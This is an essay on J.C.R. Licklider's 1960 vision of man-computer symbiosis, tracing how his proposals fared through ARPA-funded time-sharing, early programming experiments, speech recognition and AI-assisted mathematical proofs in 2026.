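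As an example, Licklider wrote that few people would leave Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed route. Paraphrasing the mathematician Norbert Wiener, he said that travelers instead keep trying to reduce "the amount by which they are not yet in the smog".

Licklider saw two ways to let people instruct a computer this way. One was to write programs that find their own procedures. A hill-climbing program, for instance, makes a small change, keeps it if the result is closer to the goal, and tries again. It can get stuck, like a driver heading for Los Angeles who reaches a lake and refuses to turn away from the city to go around it. Licklider thought the work on such programs was promising, but so far it had only demonstrated the principle.

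The other way was to give people ready-made subroutines, short programs for particular jobs, which they could call by name and string together "like the words and phrases of speech". A researcher with the six speech experiments might call one subroutine to convert the measurements, another to plot them and a third to lay the curves over one another. After seeing the plot, the researcher could choose the next subroutine. This approach was simpler, and Licklider expected it to be possible sooner. Programmers had neglected it, he thought, because such a language would have been of little value on existing computers.

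A researcher who strings subroutines together is still specifying a course of action, in longer steps, more than stating a goal. Someone who asks for a plot no longer has to specify how to draw it, but still decides that a plot comes next. That may have been an advantage for Licklider's purposes, since the person sees each result before choosing the next step. A program that finds its own procedure could go wrong in more ways, for example by multiplying every measurement by zero when told only to make six curves coincide.

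Two months after Licklider's essay, Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that anyone using a machine too fast to interrupt must make certain that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles. Licklider treated goals as the part of an instruction that people find natural to give, and did not discuss what happens when they state a goal badly.

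### A shared desk and a shared wall

Licklider thought input and output equipment was the least advanced of the partnership's requirements. Laboratories such as Lincoln had sophisticated displays, but most computers on the market offered nothing better than an electric typewriter for direct communication. He knew of no equipment that was nearly as convenient as a pencil and pad or chalk and a blackboard.

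Licklider wanted a desk surface on which the person and the computer could both draw and write. The user could give the computer a function by roughly sketching its graph, or rough out a table for the computer to redraw neatly. The computer would read the user's handwriting, perhaps only in clear block capitals, and immediately replace each handwritten character with a printed one. Users would see any misreading at once and soon learn to write legibly enough for the machine. They could also define new symbols, correct the computer's data and give it instructions as flow diagrams. He compared this to working with another engineer who was "a precise draftsman, a lightning calculator, a mnemonic wizard".

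Most of the essay concerns one person and one computer, but Licklider meant the wall display for teams controlling vehicles whose movements affect one another, as in air traffic control. The whole team needs to see some information on a common grid, but other information concerns only one or two people, and showing everything to everyone would produce clutter. A computer would have to keep the display up to date, because plotting by hand was too slow. Several designers believed they could build it with flashing lights and viewing screens that worked in turn, presumably so that each operator saw only the relevant information. Smaller individual units would let operators change the wall display from their seats.

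Licklider wrote that laboratory experiments had repeatedly favored having operators coordinate informally around one large display over the more common arrangement of seating them at separate consoles and coordinating them by computer. The console arrangement closely resembles SAGE. He cited none of the experiments and said the matter needed careful study.

### Why a commander might want to talk to a computer

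Speech was the most speculative item on the list, and Licklider, a specialist in hearing, discussed it at some length. He reported that computer engineers doubted whether talking to computers was desirable, and engineers who had worked on speech recognition whether it was feasible.

Interest in conversation with computers came largely from the thought that nobody could take a military commander or a corporation president away from work to learn to type. Licklider thought a president would want to use the machine only as a hobby, because business usually moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences, and computer specialists could operate it. But a commander might have ten minutes to make a critical decision, so the case for conversation rested mainly on this rather unusual kind of user. Licklider also saw a more modest use for a machine that recognized spoken letters and digits, since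 an untrained person can read aloud at least as fast as a trained typist can type.

Making computers speak was the easier half. A commercial voltmeter already read its measurements aloud, digit by digit, and researchers at the Haskins Laboratory had developed a code with which a computer could produce intelligible connected speech. Recognition depended on how many words the machine had to tell apart and how much the speakers varied. Bell Telephone Laboratories and Lincoln Laboratory had demonstrated 98 per cent correct recognition of naturally spoken digits several years earlier. Even that would have been awkward in a command post. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all of a seven-digit number right is

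0.98^7 ≈ 0.87

so about one such number in eight would contain a mistake. Ordinary sentences are more forgiving, because the other words often show what a misheard one must have been, but digits give no such help.

For real partnership, Licklider thought a computer would need to recognize about 2,000 spoken words, half of them basic English and half technical terms. Experts agreed that nobody could build such a recognizer yet, but several organizations would gladly have taken on the work over five years if speakers dictated clearly and without an unusual accent. Two or three years earlier, the usual estimate had been ten or fifteen years. Licklider attributed the new optimism to computers speeding up research on speech, and to some workers' belief that a sophisticated program could recognize words well without much knowledge of how speech works.

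## How the proposals and forecasts fared from 1960 to 2026

In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) made Licklider the first director of its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). The office had more money for computer research than any other federal agency, and Licklider could now fund his own proposals.

### Money for time-sharing

ARPA set up the office to improve military command and control. The study behind it, which the Institute for Defense Analyses delivered in November 1961, anticipated an automated system and never mentioned time-sharing. Licklider still made time-sharing his first priority. Eight of the first nine groups he funded worked on it, and four of the nine also received money for artificial intelligence.

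Wesley Clark, who had shown Licklider what the TX computers could do, argued against time-sharing in an MIT study group in 1960. Clark thought a shared computer could not support one person's intensive use of a display. His TX-2 served one user directly, and Ivan Sutherland used it to write Sketchpad (1963), a program for drawing on the screen with a light pen. Sketchpad, which Licklider admired greatly, came much closer to the shared desk surface in his essay than a typewriter connected to a time-shared computer did.

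Douglas Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute, had proposed to build an interactive workstation around a computer of his own. Licklider funded the group by early 1963, but asked it to connect a display to the Q-32, a large computer in Santa Monica whose time-sharing system did not yet exist. Engelbart lost most of a year as a result, and later called that first year "very unproductive" for what his project was trying to do.

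Licklider defended time-sharing on grounds of cost, but his idea of a thinking center explains the choice better. He wanted people to share memories and programs, which a computer for each person would not have let them do. Cost cannot fully explain the choice because, in a 1962 paper with a colleague, he conceded that it was becoming affordable for one person to think with a medium-sized computer, and that cost mattered less in critical military systems. In April 1963 he sent the groups he funded a memo addressed to the "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network". About three of its eight pages describe a psychologist using such a network from a console.

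IPTO later built a network, the Arpanet, but it followed Licklider's plan only in part. Licklider had imagined large centers with users attached to them, while Lawrence Roberts designed the Arpanet as a distributed network. Robert Taylor, IPTO's third director, started the project in 1966 to connect the communities of users that had grown up around the time-shared computers. Roberts knew of Licklider's enthusiasm but at first turned the job down because he preferred computer graphics. Licklider's largest practical contribution to the Arpanet was probably funding the time-sharing systems that it connected.

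### Twelve programmers and a two-hour wait

IPTO also paid for the first controlled test of whether working directly with a computer helped. Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, ran it on the same Q-32 that had frustrated Engelbart. Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to interpret algebraic equations typed at a terminal and one to find the only path through a 400-cell maze. Each programmer debugged one program online, at a terminal, and the other offline, by giving the experimenters written instructions and waiting two hours for the results.

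In a second experiment, nine trainees worked on two easier problems. In the offline condition, they ran their own programs but had to log out after every attempt, and they usually waited minutes for a free terminal.

| Problem | Programmers | Mean debugging hours, online | Mean debugging hours, offline | Mean computer seconds, online | Mean computer seconds, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | experienced | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1,266 | 907 |
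| Maze | experienced | 4.0 | 12.3 | 229 | 191 |
| Sorting | trainees | 0.71 | 4.7 | 11.1 | 109.1 |
| Cube puzzle | trainees | 9.2 | 13.6 | 290.2 | 875.3 |

The online programmers finished sooner on all four problems, but the statistical support is weak. For the experienced group, the difference in hours was not significant in the raw figures. It reached the 10 per cent level after the experimenters took square roots to reduce the effect of extreme values, and the 2.5 per cent level after they also adjusted for how fast each person wrote code. Running three analyses makes a chance result more likely, and a cautious correction would raise the 2.5 per cent to as much as 7.5. The difference in computer time was not significant in any of the three analyses.

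The offline hours also include waiting, which alone could account for both gaps. The 8.3 hours on the maze equal about four two-hour waits, and the 15.7 hours on the algebra problem about eight. This matters because Licklider expected a person at a computer to think differently as well as wait less. The trainees' results are some evidence for that, since their advantage online was considerably larger than the time they spent waiting for a terminal, and they also used less computer time. Sackman and colleagues suggested that a programmer who is not interrupted does not have to "warm up" to the problem again. The evidence is weak, however, because there were only nine trainees and the significance levels were 13 per cent for hours and 8 per cent for computer time.

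Among the experienced programmers, results varied much more between individuals than between the two ways of working. On the algebra problem, the slowest programmer took 170 hours and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. This range includes both people who worked online and people who worked offline, so it somewhat overstates how much the programmers themselves differed. Even so, working online cut this group's average time by a factor of about three at most. Licklider had studied one person, and these figures suggest how much another person's results might have differed from his.

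In 1967, Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticized the first experiment in the journal that had published Licklider's essay. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, he objected that the online tools were too crude to show what working online could do. After changing a line, a programmer had to translate the whole program again, which took 10 or 15 minutes at the terminal, compared with about 10 seconds on better systems. Programmers on the Q-32 also had to refer to locations in a running program by numerical address instead of by name. Lampson wrote that the online system often seemed to its users like an offline one with a short wait, and that with so few participants the numbers were only "qualitative indications".

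Lampson also calculated the costs, using prices of about $350 an hour for computer time and at least $10 an hour for a programmer. At those prices, the average algebra program cost about $468 to debug online and $590 offline, and the average maze program cost $62 online and $142 offline. The extra computer time was worth paying for, though the comparison includes the offline programmers' waiting time at the full hourly rate, when they could have spent some of it on other work. So by 1966, Licklider's premise that a computer's time was too valuable for one person had begun to fail, at least for programming.

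### The dated forecasts

Licklider attached dates to some of his expectations and made one prediction about paper without a date.

| Forecast in the essay | Date implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that recognizes about 2,000 spoken words | about 1965 | About 20 years late |
| Thinking centers that combine a library with tools for thinking | 1970 to 1975 | The network arrived on time, the library did not |
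| Technical papers will stay on paper, with only data and references in the computer | none | Wrong |
| Machines alone will do little thinking of military significance before 1980 | 1980 | Right, and too early as a date for their arrival |

The speech recognition forecast was the least accurate of those with dates. In 1976, after a five-year ARPA program, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy recognized about 1,000 words, and only in sentences that followed a restricted grammar. IBM's Tangora recognized more than 2,000 in the mid-1980s, but speakers had to pause after every word. Both systems needed rather little knowledge of how speech works, as some of the optimists of 1960 had expected, but far more computing power than anyone had in 1965.

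The parts of Licklider's thinking center arrived at different times. Most computer makers had announced time-sharing systems by 1965, and the Arpanet connected its first computers in 1969. A user in 1975 could therefore reach a distant computer over a network, much as Licklider had imagined, but could not read most of the technical literature there because memory was still too expensive. Licklider had allowed that memory prices might change, and they fell so far that researchers now routinely publish whole papers online.

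The Air Force group's forecast that machines would not do much thinking on their own before 1980 was correct by a wide margin. In 1983 ARPA, by then called DARPA, was still only starting a large program to develop machine intelligence for military use. The interim before such machines lasted much longer than the 15 years Licklider had suggested, though well short of the 500 he had considered possible.

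### Sutherland's laboratory

Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider at IPTO in 1964, doubted that the partnership was worth aiming for. At a symposium in February 1965, he discussed a proposed laboratory in which a mathematician would prove theorems with a computer's help. He said the laboratory would be "useless" if artificial intelligence researchers built a machine that proved new theorems by itself. He expected interest to move, in the distant future, to computers that sense and act on the world directly.

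Sutherland gave no date, and the objection depends on the date. A laboratory that is useful for 60 years before a machine replaces it has been a good investment. But his supposition came true in late 2026, and three results from two weeks of November and December show how much was left for the mathematicians to do.

The first is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem, after which, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

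His example is a step that mathematicians had good reason to think impossible. An older proof of a related theorem uses multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is 1,000,000. In Licklider's division of labor, people think of the mechanisms and computers carry them out. Here Alpöge chose the problem and the direction, but Claude came up with the most surprising mechanism.

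Claude and Alpöge also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the Lean proof ran to 17 million lines, probably more than people had ever written in the language, and independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had accepted it. If a line averages 40 characters of 8 bits, storing the proof at Licklider's dollar a bit would have cost more than $5 billion. Lean is a fair example of the laboratory Sutherland had in mind, and it remained useful when a machine could prove theorems, because the machine used it.

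In the second case, people contributed at a later stage. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight (length, for example) that connects every point in a network. The fastest known method that made no random choices took very slightly more than linear time, meaning that its running time grew a little faster than the size of the network. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one that takes linear time. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that his wife, also a complexity theorist, had spent about two years on the problem. He quotes the three as writing that an AI model produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked, simplified and clarified the argument, whereas Licklider had expected the computer to tidy up the person's work.

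The third result concerns operators, rules that move every point of a space in a regular way. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many complex dimensions, every operator maps some line into itself. The invariant subspace problem asks whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense. On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample, an operator that maps no closed subspace into itself except the whole space and the single point zero. An unreleased Claude model found it, and the company's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

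The audit site Go Check Yourself then rebuilt the computer-readable version and ran it through three proof checkers. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) also found that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, not the broader class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians already had counterexamples. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, because a proof checker only confirms that a proof establishes the statement it is given.

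Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. It is hard to dispute that AI has overtaken people at solving stated problems in mathematics. But Licklider's first aim was for computers to help formulate problems, and people had formulated all three of these long before, so the proofs are poor evidence about whether that aim has been met.

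### Whether two do better than one

The three proofs also do not show whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone, which they must if partnerships are to keep producing the main advances. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened results when the AI was better. Combinations did better on creative tasks than on decisions, but relatively few of the experiments included creative tasks.

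*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) suggests one reason. In its experiment, 1,298 people received descriptions of medical problems. When the chatbots were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people without them. Users often left out information the chatbot needed. The models are now old, and the users were members of the public, not doctors, so the size of the gap may not last. Still, Licklider had feared that language would be the most serious obstacle to partnership, and these users had trouble even with a machine that understood ordinary English.

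### Partnership as a choice

Sutherland and Licklider both assumed that machines would eventually do the thinking alone, but they disagreed about what to do until then. Unger and Narayanan (2026) reject that assumption in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*. They argue that AI, like any technology, can develop in several directions, and that companies and universities put too much effort into replacing people. They accept some automation, but want researchers to work on the technical problems that matter for collaboration, which research aimed at automation tends to neglect.

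One of these is to build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps. Developers usually judge an agent by its final output, and often have no records of how people do the work. A training set of a thousand finished Renaissance paintings, for instance, contains no sketches or revisions. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine coding agents that produce only finished machine code, which people can hardly read. Programmers could not correct or build on it, and the agents would replace them instead of making them more capable.

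This is a good argument about what people should build, but it only partly answers Sutherland. If an agent working alone produces better results, its customers will have little reason to pay for a partnership. The case for partnership is stronger where nobody can easily check the final result. A mathematician can trust a Lean proof without following it, but a patient or a client has no such check on medical or legal advice. In those cases, a visible chain of reasoning has some value even if it makes the system perform somewhat worse.

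Unger and Narayanan also call for agents fast enough to work with people in real time. They write that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes to think after every question, you would at best be delegating to that person rather than having a conversation. Licklider worried about the opposite problem, that a person would keep an expensive computer waiting. People who have to wait for a slow agent soon learn to hand over several jobs at once and come back later for the results, much as scientists did at the computer centers of the 1950s.
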